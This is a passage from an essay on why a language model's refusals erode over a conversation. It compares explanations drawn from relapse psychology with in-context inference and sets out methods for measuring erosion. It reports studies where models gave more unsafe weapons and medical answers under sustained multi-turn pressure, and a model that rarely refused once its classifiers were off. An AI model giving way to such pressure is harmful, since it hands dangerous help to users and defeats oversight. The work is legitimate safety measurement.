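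The other substitute is a game between two people. In *The fragility of cooperation* (2002), Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues had 45 pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money, typically for about 1,800 rounds. Once a pair had settled into steady cooperation or steady defection, the experimenters falsely told each player that the other had switched. Later they told both players, again falsely, that the old pattern had resumed.

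Cooperation was more common than defection but much easier to disturb. One false defection still had a visible effect after seven rounds of apparent cooperation. In pairs that had settled into defection, one false defection undid the effect of four false cooperations. If a person's trust in herself works the same way, one lapse will do more damage than one success can repair.

The inference depends mostly on that "if". The payoffs explain some of the asymmetry, since continuing to cooperate with a defector loses money, while continuing to defect against a cooperator is very profitable. Players can also defect to punish each other, which successive selves can't do. And each player was reacting to someone else's supposed defection, not to one of her own. The study shows that trust between people can be fragile in the way the theory requires, but it doesn't show that a lapse affects self-trust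 in the same way.

### What happens after a broken diet or a first cigarette

Clinicians have described something much closer to Ainslie's mechanism. The psychologist Alan Marlatt called it the *abstinence violation effect*, a reaction that can turn a lapse into a full relapse. Someone who has given up smoking has one cigarette, blames it on a lasting weakness in herself, feels guilty and loses confidence that she can stop. Monterosso and Ainslie (2009), in *The Picoeconomic Approach to Addictions*, treat this reaction as a side effect of self-control. On their view, someone who has made every cigarette a test of whether she can quit has more to lose by smoking one.

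People do seem to react this way, but it is less clear that the reaction causes the relapse. In the 1990s, Saul Shiffman and colleagues had smokers who were trying to quit record their lapses on handheld computers soon after they happened. Confidence fell and guilt rose after a lapse, but the reactions that Marlatt's theory emphasises were mostly poor predictors of who went on to relapse. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because the most dependent smokers may both lose more confidence and relapse sooner.

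In a 1977 experiment by Maisto and colleagues, people craved alcohol more when they believed they had drunk some, whether or not the drink contained any. The obvious alternative explanation, a chemical effect of the first dose, therefore can't fully account for the craving. The result fits a theory about expectations, but many drinkers have learned that alcohol makes them want more, so the belief could produce craving without changing how they expect to behave next week.

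Research on dieting has a similar history. In an experiment that Herman and Mack published in 1975, students drank zero, one or two milkshakes, then ate as much ice cream as they liked in what they were told was a taste test. Students who didn't diet ate less ice cream after a milkshake, but habitual dieters ate more. Herman and Janet Polivy studied this "disinhibited eating" for decades, and later versions of the experiment suggested that the effect depended on whether dieters *believed* the first food was fattening.

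The finding appears mainly when researchers identify dieters with Herman and Polivy's own questionnaire, and often disappears when they use other questionnaires. Tomiyama and colleagues followed people's eating in daily life in 2009 and found that dieters did not overeat after breaking their diets.

Even where the effect is real, it may not involve a loss of confidence. Suppose a dieter allows herself 1,500 calories a day and a milkshake takes her over the limit. She has already missed that day's target, so eating ice cream as well can't break it again, and she may fully expect to start again tomorrow. She would then be eating the ice cream because her limit is daily, without having become less confident about keeping to it. To distinguish this from Ainslie's explanation, researchers would have to check whether she is also worse at keeping to her limit the next day.

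### Other reasons why one act leads to another

People often repeat a behaviour when no temptation is involved. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. When this was the first request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign on the same subject. This is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The effect is usually far smaller than in that experiment. When Beaman and colleagues combined the studies in 1983, they found a weak average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one.

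One explanation is Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, which argued that people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, much as an outsider would. A householder who has put up a small sign may conclude that she is the sort of person who supports good causes. This is close to Bénabou and Tirole's idea that people learn about their willpower from their behaviour, but in Bem's theory the householder could act on her new view of herself without thinking about future choices, even if she expected no more requests.

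Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009), in *Acts of Benevolence*, proposed instead that giving in to the first requests uses up self-control, which leaves people less able to refuse the next. They reported support from six field and laboratory experiments. Their explanation depends on willpower running down with use, and later attempts to reproduce that effect have found it to be small or absent. Researchers still dispute whether the effect is real, which makes it a weak basis for explaining anything else.

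Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from the 1950s, says that a person who acts against her beliefs feels discomfort. She may reduce it by changing the beliefs, and the same act then becomes easier. In the standard test, called induced compliance, students write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than those under orders, who can blame the experimenter.

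In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a repeat of this test in 39 laboratories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, nearly 4,900 people in 19 countries took part. Most of the laboratories had students write in favour of higher tuition fees. These students became more favourable to the increase than a group who wrote on a neutral topic, but it made no difference whether they had been free to refuse. So acting against an opinion can change it, though apparently not for the reason textbooks give. The essay writers had to think up arguments for higher fees, and may simply have found some of them convincing. The result is also hard to explain by self-perception, since people should infer little about their attitudes from an act done under orders.

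In neuroscience, a habit is a response that a cue triggers regardless of what the person currently thinks of the outcome, so it needs neither beliefs nor attitudes. Wang and Monterosso doubt that habit in this sense explains most bad habits. Someone who drives to her old office by mistake turns round as soon as she notices, but a relapsing smoker usually knows she is on her way to buy cigarettes. Smokers also respond to small daily payments for abstaining, which they wouldn't do if smoking had become insensitive to its results. Habits build up over many repetitions, so a single lapse should strengthen a habit very little.

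A lapse could instead strengthen the temptation itself. *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (Brown, 2008) presents a model in which each time a person gives in, the next temptation grows stronger, and each time she resists, it grows weaker. She may resist today because giving in would affect her later choices, even when she knows exactly how many are left. She acts as though she were protecting a precedent, but she has no doubts about herself. She may also give in now *because* she foresees that she will resist later, which is reminiscent of Khan and Dhar's results.

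Moral licensing predicts the reverse of the usual pattern, with keeping a rule today making a lapse tomorrow more likely because people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave a little worse. Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies in 2015 and found an average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations, but later corrections for unpublished studies that found no effect brought it much closer to zero. Khan and Dhar's magazine experiment hints at the same balancing. Among participants who hadn't known in advance about the second week's choice, 67% switched between the serious and the frivolous kind of magazine, so they didn't feel bound to follow their first choice as a precedent.

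### How strong the human case is

The evidence is strongest for the parts of the theory that don't involve self-prediction. People and rats choose more patiently when one decision settles several outcomes, roughly as hyperbolic discounting predicts. There is also reasonable evidence that lapses lower people's confidence, at least among smokers trying to quit.

The step from lower confidence to the next lapse has the weakest support. The best evidence for it is that people become more patient when someone suggests that today's choice predicts later ones. But those people hadn't lapsed, and the suggestion made a first choice seem more important instead of lowering their confidence after a failure. A decisive experiment would take people who had all just broken the same resolution, randomly raise or lower their confidence that they would keep it in future, and test whether those with lower confidence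 were more likely to lapse again.

Such an experiment would be difficult and perhaps unethical with recovering addicts. Without it, Ainslie's mechanism is a plausible explanation of some human relapses, but several other explanations predict much the same behaviour. The evidence from people therefore gives no reason to favour his mechanism over others when explaining why a language model's refusals fail.

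## What each explanation predicts for a model

Suppose a model normally declines to print full song lyrics but has printed them for one song, and the user now asks for another. The model is more likely to comply than it would be in a fresh conversation. Ainslie's mechanism could produce that change, but so could at least three simpler ones. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the conversation in a way that affects one mechanism but not another.

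### Four ways one reply could lead to the next

According to the precedent account, the model uses its lapse in the transcript to forecast its later replies. It now predicts that it will print later songs whether or not it declines this time, so declining would not protect later refusals. This explanation requires all four of Ainslie's conditions: more requests of this kind will come, near and far value conflict, the forecast depends on the present reply, and the present reply responds to the forecast.

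The conflict between near and far value is probably the hardest condition for a model to meet. Ainslie's account requires weighing many later rewards together against one temptation. But the reward OpenAI described for GPT-5 scores a single answer, so the model gains nothing by withholding something useful now in order to refuse more reliably later. Rewards for whole conversations might create that incentive, so the precedent account is still possible.

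The self-image account assumes less about the model, which only has to treat the printed song as a sign that it is the kind of assistant that prints lyrics, and act accordingly. Bem similarly thought that people infer their attitudes from what they do. The model doesn't have to predict further requests or weigh immediate value against later value. It could use its self-image to predict its later replies, but that prediction wouldn't affect the present one.

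On the continuation account, the model extends the pattern in its context. The text so far runs request, lyrics, request, so lyrics are most likely to come next, whoever wrote the earlier ones. This explanation requires none of the four conditions and no belief about the model itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer it for a similar pattern in arithmetic, where models made more mistakes after reading a history that contained mistakes. They also compare the pattern to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors", which is closer to the self-image account, so the same result can evidently suggest both explanations.

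The situation account also requires none of the four conditions, but it does involve a belief. The model infers from the song it already printed that this user owns the rights, or that this service allows lyrics. That inference may be correct. If an earlier turn established that the user wrote the songs, the model is right to print the next one, and doing so is not a failure.

### Why a rising curve fits all four

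Take the situation account and some invented numbers. A model gives 5% credence to being in a permissive conversation, one where requests like this are answered. In such conversations a request gets a compliant reply 95% of the time, and in all others 10% of the time. The expected rate of compliance at the start is

0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%

Then the context gains one compliant reply. Such a reply is 9.5 times as likely in a permissive conversation as in any other (95% against 10%), so the odds that this conversation is permissive rise from 1:19 to 1:2, a credence of 33%. Expected compliance is now 38%. A second compliant reply raises the credence to 83% and expected compliance to 80%. A third raises expected compliance to 93%.

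This looks very much like a rule collapsing after a lapse, but the model has no resolution to protect or confidence to lose. The calculation doesn't include any choice after the next one.

The self-image account gives exactly the same numbers if "a permissive assistant" replaces "a permissive conversation". The continuation account gives similar numbers without assuming any beliefs. If each compliant reply in the context multiplies the odds of another by five, compliance goes from 14% to 45% to 81%, and slightly unequal multipliers would match the original figures.

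The precedent account can also produce the curve. Suppose the pull towards complying is spread evenly across requests, from zero to the full value of the later refusals at stake. The model forecasts how often it will refuse later if it refuses now, and how often if it complies. It refuses when the gap between the two forecasts, multiplied by that full value, is greater than the pull. With a gap of 86 percentage points, it refuses 86% of requests and complies with 14%. If one lapse cuts the gap to 62 points and another cuts it to 20, compliance rises to 38% and then 80%.

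So we can learn almost nothing about which mechanism is responsible just by measuring how compliance rises with the number of earlier lapses. Selection could also contribute to the rise.

### The research behind the example

Language models change their behaviour in response to examples in their context, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers treat this as inference. On this view, a model learns many hidden concepts during pretraining, such as tasks, topics and characters, and then infers from the context which of them applies.

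Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied this with characters that post-training normally suppresses, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, whether it would say various statements. The context held up to 128 such questions, each with the answer the character would give, and they measured the probability that the model would answer the next one in character. As the number of answered questions grew, this probability followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, then rising steeply and levelling off.

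Their formula for the curve adds prior belief to evidence:

log odds of the concept = b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before any of them, γ is the weight of an example, and α sets how quickly further examples lose weight. In the example of the permissive conversation, b is the logarithm of 1/19, or −2.94, and γ is the logarithm of 9.5, or 2.25. α is zero, so every reply has its full weight. The model gives the two possibilities equal probability when N = 2.94/2.25 = 1.3, so the second reply changes which one has the higher probability. If α were 0.5, two compliant replies would raise expected compliance to 58% rather than 80%.

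Bigelow and colleagues also changed the starting point directly by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations. This moved the whole curve left or right, as a change in b should. Their formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples needed for the character to become dominant, with a correlation of 0.97.

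This is good evidence that belief updating can describe such curves. But it could support the self-image account as much as the situation account, because the hidden concept was a character and the examples were in the assistant's own turns. The main tests also used small models, concepts that were either present or absent, and contexts in which every example pointed the same way.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to ordinary prose by asking a model, after each sentence of a story, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The ratings followed the plot sensibly, and the researchers could predict them from the model's internal activations. But they acknowledge that the weight of evidence varies enormously with the text, which makes a simple formula hard to apply. In a long chat, one earlier reply may matter a great deal and another not at all.

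### How far models depart from Bayes' rule

An exact Bayesian reasoner would have a surprising property. In the example, the first reply is compliant 14% of the time, which raises expected compliance to 38%. It is a refusal 86% of the time, which lowers expected compliance to 10%. The average of the two outcomes is

0.14 × 38% + 0.86 × 10% = 14%

which is where the model began. If its own replies are the only new evidence, average compliance never changes, however long the conversation lasts. Instead, the conversations drift apart. About 5% of them end up near 95% compliance and the rest near 10%, although they all began alike and differed only in which replies the software happened to sample.

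A model of this kind would be more likely to comply after it had already complied, but its refusals would not become rarer on average. If they do become rarer, either the user's messages are adding evidence or the model isn't updating as Bayes' rule requires.

Models probably don't follow the rule exactly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the property just described, which statisticians call the martingale property. They found violations and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, had seven models gather evidence over several turns. Larger models did better, and their updates occasionally matched the correct answer.

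This doesn't rule out the situation or self-image account, since a model can draw a rough inference from its context without getting the arithmetic right. But it means the percentages in the example illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts for any real system.

A more awkward problem is that inference and copying can operate together. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long strings of words, each produced by a random walk around a hidden map with a word at every location. One map was a grid and the other a ring. A model could predict the next word by copying a word that had followed the current one earlier in the string, or by working out the map.

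When the context mixed the two maps, the model's activations represented both of them separately, which simple copying wouldn't produce. The experimenters then transplanted activations from a grid context into a ring context, and the model's predictions shifted towards neighbours on the grid, including pairs of words that had never appeared side by side in the ring context. But the shift came later and less easily for those unseen pairs, so copying seemed to matter too. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies and uses a representation of the map. If the same is true of refusals, the continuation and situation accounts may each partly explain a single reply.

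### What should happen when the conversation changes

The table gives each explanation's prediction for seven changes to a conversation. "The effect" means how much an earlier compliant reply raises compliance above the cold baseline.

| Change | Precedent | Self-image | Continuation | Situation | Does it separate the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant the compliant reply | Effect stays if the model takes the reply as its own | Effect stays if the model takes the reply as its own | Effect stays | Effect stays | Only if the model notices the planting |
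| Attribute the reply to another author | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect stays | Effect mostly stays | Sharply, into two pairs |
| Excuse the reply as an exception | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks | Effect stays | Depends on the excuse | Partly |
| Announce how many similar requests will follow | More to come, more refusals; none to come, no effect | No change | No change | No consistent change | Sharply: precedent against the rest |
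| Replace the compliant reply with a refusal | Compliance falls | Compliance falls | Compliance falls | Compliance falls | No |
| Delete the history | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | No |
| Swap a bright-line rule for a vague one | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks | Effect stays | Effect shrinks | Partly |

Announcing how many similar requests will follow is the most direct test of Ainslie's mechanism, because only the precedent account gives later requests a role. In the invented version above, compliance after two lapses was 80%. Under the precedent account, compliance falls to 60% if the model is told that twice as many similar requests will follow, because twice as much is at stake. If it is told that none will follow, nothing is at stake and it always complies, whether or not it lapsed earlier. The belief-updating account predicts 80% in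 both cases. A real model presumably has other reasons to refuse, so only the direction of the predicted changes matters.

However, an announcement can also reveal something about the user. A model told to expect forty more requests for lyrics may infer that the user is running a test or compiling a songbook. Experimenters can check for this by announcing the same number of harmless, unrelated requests. They should probably also compare "no more like this" with an open-ended series, because an exact number would let a model reason backwards from the last request, as the drinker with exactly three evenings could.

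Attributing the lapse to a different author separates the precedent and self-image accounts from the other two. Someone else's lapse shouldn't change what a model expects of itself or how it views its own character, but it is still part of the pattern and may still show what the service permits. Only the reply's stated author should change, not its wording or its place in the context. The new author also has to be sufficiently different from the model, because a model might reasonably treat a lapse by another copy of itself as evidence about its own later replies.

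An experimenter can separate the continuation and situation accounts by keeping the compliant replies the same and adding an excuse that changes what the context implies about permission. If a message explains that the first song was in the public domain and this one isn't, a model that had inferred a general permission should go back to declining, whereas one that was extending a pattern should keep complying. A vaguer excuse, such as "that was a special case", could instead encourage compliance by suggesting that special cases are allowed here.

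Bright lines are less useful than Ainslie's theory might suggest for telling his explanation apart from one based on a belief about the situation. He explains their strength by how far a clear breach lowers a person's forecast of their own behavior, but a belief about the situation would respond in the same way. Suppose the rule is vague, so that borderline replies count as compliance and appear 50% of the time even in ordinary conversations, instead of 10%. One such reply then raises expected compliance only from 52% to 54%, rather than from 14% to 38% as under the clear rule. A clear breach is stronger evidence about almost anything, so comparing clear and vague rules provides evidence mainly against the continuation account.

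Every explanation predicts that replacing the compliant reply with a refusal will lower compliance. In the belief-updating example, compliance falls from 14% to 10%. Jordan found that compliance rose after a refusal in some models, and suggests that the model continues the policy its refusal stated. A refusal that objects only to the extreme part of a request would then not cover a milder request. If that is right, an experimenter needs to read what the model refused and why before assuming that the refusal makes another more likely.

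Deleting the whole history may work as a remedy, but it is a poor test because it removes the evidence for every account at once. Replacing the history with a summary, such as "the assistant has printed two songs", is more informative. The summary keeps what the precedent, self-image and situation accounts depend on, but removes most of the pattern that the continuation account depends on.

Even this version is hard to interpret, because models weigh a summary differently from a full record. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and used how much each model's answer changed to work out how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. The correct value was 64 in both cases, but the models' values ranged from 20 to 53 for the list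 and from 9 to 151 for the count. When the models first wrote the counts into the context in a reasoning step, the values ranged from 58 to 67 for both.

Li and colleagues also found that a model can take in a statement without acting on it. When the experimenters stated the coin's rate, Llama-3.1-8B's explicit estimates changed but its prediction of the next toss hardly did, although that prediction followed the listed results fairly closely. Attributions, excuses and announcements are also statements, so if one of them leaves a model's compliance unchanged, the account that predicted a change may be wrong, or the model may not have used the statement. A harmless task in which the same kind of statement ought to change what the model does is a better check than asking it afterwards how many requests remain, because it could answer that question correctly without using the number in its replies.

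### Mixed cases and imitation

Several mechanisms may contribute to the same effect. Suppose that a model's own lapse raises compliance from 14% to 38%, while the same reply attributed to someone else raises it from 14% to 30%. Roughly two thirds of the rise then does not depend on whose lapse it was. The rest could come from precedent or self-image, and an announcement could help distinguish them.

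Compliance rates are easier to compare as odds than as percentage points, because the same change in odds moves the rate more when it is near 50%. A mechanism that doubles the odds of compliance adds 11 points if the rate starts at 14% and 17 points if it starts at 50%. A weak mechanism can therefore look important when others have already brought the rate close to 50%.

The mixture may also change with the setting. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a yes or no into the model's own turn. In one of 22 models, changing the developer's opening instructions mostly reversed the inserted word's influence on the next answer. A model might likewise extend a pattern under one set of instructions and draw conclusions about its role under another.

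Imitation is the hardest case because models learn from human writing, which presumably includes many accounts of failed diets and relapses. A model might write "I already broke the rule, so I may as well go on" because people write that after a lapse, and then comply because that is how those stories continue. It would have no stake in its later replies. This is a form of the continuation account in which the model continues a familiar human story as well as the pattern of the conversation. Such a sentence in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence for the precedent account.

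A model that imitates people could pass most of the tests for Ainslie's mechanism. People don't usually treat a stranger's lapse as their own, they accept excuses, and they react more strongly to a clear breach than to a vague one, so the model would do the same. It might also comply more readily when told that a request is the last, since "just one last time" is a common line in stories about people breaking their own rules.

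Finer differences would be harder for a model to copy from human writing. By Ainslie's arithmetic, a rule should be easier to keep when nine later choices are at stake than when four are, but stories about relapse rarely depend on such numbers. Experimenters could also use an arbitrary rule, such as never starting a reply with a vowel. People seldom write about breaking a rule like that, so the model would have little to imitate.

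If, however, an experimenter changes only the model's forecast of its later replies and the present reply changes too, the model would be using the forecast as Ainslie's last two conditions require, even if it had learned to do so from human stories. It would still be unclear whether the model has anything to gain by refusing later, but a lapse would make the next one more likely by changing the model's forecast.

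## Measuring whether refusals erode over a conversation

Before asking why a model's refusals weaken, an experimenter has to establish that they do. A simple count of refusals at each turn can fall even without refusal erosion, for instance because the later requests were milder or because the judge became stricter. A sound measurement takes six steps:

1. Fix a set of comparable requests and use each one both early and late.
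2. Measure the cold baseline for each request.
3. Make the same requests after neutral conversations of matching length.
4. Have a judge label each reply without seeing what came before.
5. Keep scoring after the first lapse.
6. Count blocks by a separate classifier apart from the model's own refusals.

### Comparable requests and two baselines

If harder requests fall at later turns, their difficulty can be mistaken for an effect of the conversation's length. *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks* (2026) tested two small open models on questions about networks, not refusals, in eight-turn conversations. Accuracy dipped at some positions because hard questions happened to fall there, but it was higher over the last four turns than over the first four (92.3% against 84.8% for one model, 65.2% against 58.9% for the other). Using every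 request equally often at every position removes this problem.

The cold baseline measures how often a request succeeds with no history. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), an attacking model made up to eight attempts to get DeepSeek-Chat to accept a false fact. Each attempt was in a fresh conversation, so no earlier refusal could influence a later reply. An item counted as a success if any attempt so far had worked. This cumulative success rate tends to rise with more attempts even when refusals don't erode. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the share of items with at least one success is 10% after one attempt and 57% after eight.

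A cold baseline can't separate the length of a conversation from its content, which is why the third step is needed. Take the model that normally declines to print song lyrics, and suppose that it complies with 14% of requests in fresh conversations, 16% after twenty turns of neutral chat and 40% after twenty turns of pressure from the user. The total rise then splits into two parts:

40 − 14 = (16 − 14) + (40 − 16)

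Length accounts for 2 points and the content of the conversation for 24. Without the neutral conversations, all 26 points could be mistaken for an effect of length. The two kinds of conversation should match in tokens as well as turns, since twenty turns of argument can be much longer than twenty turns of small talk.

Detecting a small effect of conversation length takes a lot of data. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a rise from 14% to 16% takes about 5,000 independent conversations in each condition, while a rise from 14% to 24% takes about 250. Repeating the same few requests doesn't fully solve this, because the results may not hold for other requests.

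No conversation is completely neutral. Jordan found that answering one harmless factual question made models less willing to give a damning opinion. Twenty answers to harmless questions are also a run of compliant replies, which, on the continuation account, might encourage more compliance. It is probably best to use several kinds of filler, such as small talk, questions and answers, and a long pasted document. If they all give the same result, the filler's length is a more likely explanation than its content.

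### Judging the replies

Most experimenters use another language model to judge the replies. After reading twenty turns of pressure for dangerous information, that judge may be more likely to label an ambiguous reply unsafe. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) labelled every reply in 300 five-turn conversations, with refusal as one of four labels, and gave the judge the whole transcript up to each reply. The judge needs the earlier turns to interpret a reply like "yes, the second one". But if every test request makes sense by itself, the judge needs only the request and the reply.

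Even this may not make the judging fully blind, because a reply's style can reveal what came before it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, compared three ways of handling simulated users with unsupported beliefs, over 27 conversations of twelve turns. They removed the experimental instructions from the transcripts before judging, but a simple program could still identify a conversation's condition from the assistant's text 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. A study of erosion can use the same check to test whether a program can distinguish late replies from early ones by style alone. If it can, a judge might too.

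Scoring has to continue after the first lapse because models sometimes recover. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations. That figure is the right one for someone worried about harm, since a later refusal doesn't undo advice already given. But it doesn't show that 742 of the 2,864 conversations with an unsafe reply ended with a reply that was not unsafe.

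A test that stops at the first lapse can't distinguish an isolated lapse from a collapse, and Ainslie's theory allows for both. A trend line can also hide the difference. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how models answer simulated children over five questions and fitted a straight line to the scores in each conversation. Quality often declined, even for models that did well on single questions. But a straight line through the three *TAF-MED* averages would show unsafe replies rising by about 13 points a turn, even though they became rarer on the third turn.

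The last step is to measure the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, which can hide a large change in the model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. With the full production safeguards, every version refused the requests in one of the biology tests, so a user of the finished service could not have told them apart by this test. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

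Some safeguards also hand a task to another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the safeguards switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the reply, so anyone scoring only the replies would have credited the later ones to the wrong model. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both would be sensible for refusal tests too.

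### Why compliance can follow compliance when nothing carries over

Even after all these steps, higher compliance after a lapse may be due to selection. Suppose there are 200 conversations with two requests each. In half of the conversations, the model answers each request 90% of the time, and in the other half, it answers each request 10% of the time. The first reply does not affect the second. The table shows the expected results.

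| | Complies first | Complies first, then again | Refuses first | Refuses first, then complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy conversations | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 hard conversations | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| All 200 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 18 |

The model complies 82% of the time after complying and 18% of the time after refusing. The rates differ because the first reply indicates which kind of conversation this is, not because one lapse makes another more likely. A transcript archive of any size would show the same pattern.

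Differences between conversations can't make refusals rarer on average, though, as long as every conversation continues and the requests stay comparable. In the example, average compliance is 50% on both the first and second requests, and it would still be 50% on the hundredth.

If an experimenter drops each conversation at its first lapse, a model's refusals can seem to harden even though the model hasn't changed. The conversations in which the model gives in easily leave the sample early, so compliance among the rest might fall, for example, from 50% on the first request to 18% on the second and 11% on the third. The share of conversations with at least one lapse would then rise from 50% to 59% and 63.5%, starting steeply and then flattening. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which most lapses came by the third of five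 turns and refusals that held until then tended to hold throughout. The later turns may have had no further influence, but a mixture of easy and hard topics would produce a similar curve.

Measuring how often each request succeeds in a fresh conversation removes part of the problem. If an easy request succeeds 90% of the time in a fresh conversation and 90% of the time after a lapse, the lapse made no difference. But conversations differ in other ways too. A simulated user who happens to find a persuasive line early on will probably keep using it, and testing the request on its own wouldn't reveal that.

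Randomising the history deals with all such differences at once. Before making a request, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the model will see a history with a compliant reply or one with a refusal. Each group then contains about as many easy conversations as hard ones. In the example, both groups would comply 50% of the time, and the gap of 64 points would disappear. If a real experiment still showed a gap larger than chance could explain, the history must have caused it. The experimenter has to supply the earlier reply, because a reply the model generates itself can't be assigned at random.

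Researchers can randomise length and pressure in the same way, by drawing lots to decide whether each request comes after neutral chat or after pressure. This is much easier because they don't have to change the model's earlier replies.

### What happened over 101 turns

Multi-turn safety tests usually last three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis ran much longer conversations and kept scoring after the first unsafe reply. They tested three open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with a request for either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the original aim. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

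They measure conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both speakers, starting with the opening request at depth 0. The model replies at odd depths and the simulated user writes at even ones, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For the short conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives at every step, for both speakers. This gave a tree with 2,048 paths to depth 11, and they grew ten such trees for each model and request. Such a tree soon becomes too large to compute, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 single paths to depth 101 for each model and request.

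| Model | Request | Safe at depth 1 | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for depth 1 are rough because each tree starts with only two replies. Ten trees give 20 replies, and even if all 20 are safe, the true safe-reply rate could be as low as about 86%. But this uncertainty is much too small to explain the later falls. Selection can't explain them either, since the conversations continued after a lapse.

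Another possible explanation is that the simulated user became more aggressive, so Salmani and Lewis ran the classifier on the user's messages too. These generally became milder. After depth 30 to 40, the classifier rated about half or more of them as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. They take this as a sign that the model was responding to the accumulated history and not just to the latest message.

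That is plausible, but a user who is already getting answers doesn't need to write anything alarming. A classifier would likely rate "What comes next?" as harmless, even though it may be a request for the next part of a dangerous explanation. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a user can pursue the harmful aim indirectly through a message rated safe. The milder messages could therefore be a result of the model's compliance, in which case they don't show that the pressure had eased.

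They also mean the late requests weren't comparable with the opening one. A simple improvement would be to repeat the opening request word for word at, say, depths 20, 50 and 100, and compare the results with its cold baseline. The study shows that these models gave more unsafe replies as conversations continued, which matters for safety, but it doesn't measure refusal erosion in the strict sense.

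The results are also hard to generalise because the models are small by current standards and two requests are too few to show how common the decline is across harmful requests. One classifier did all the labelling, and Salmani and Lewis note that other judges might treat partial answers differently and that an increasingly hostile conversation could influence the scoring. They didn't compare the results with neutral conversations or control for the accumulation of the models' own replies. They describe the work as a proof of concept and don't claim to have found the cause of the decline.

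### Is it length or content?

Safety began to fall at around depth 3 or 4, which is about the model's second reply. Averaged over the table's six rows, the share of safe replies dropped by 47 points between the first reply and the sixth, but by only 19 points over the next 45 replies. Six replies are not a long context for a current model, so something in those first exchanges presumably mattered more than their length.

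The conversations in *TAF-MED* also suggest that extra turns don't weaken a refusal by themselves. Unsafe replies became far more common on the second turn, then somewhat less common on the third. If each extra turn weakened the refusal, the rate should have kept rising. The follow-up messages may have differed in strength, but that would be an effect of content rather than length.

The slow later decline in Salmani and Lewis's conversations is harder to interpret. Length might well cause it, with each further exchange slightly weakening the influence of training, but so might a steady accumulation of unsafe replies. Neutral conversations with 51 replies would help to decide between these explanations. If a model refused the opening request as often at the end of such a conversation as in a fresh one, that would rule out length alone as the cause for that model and request.

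### What is known about deployed models

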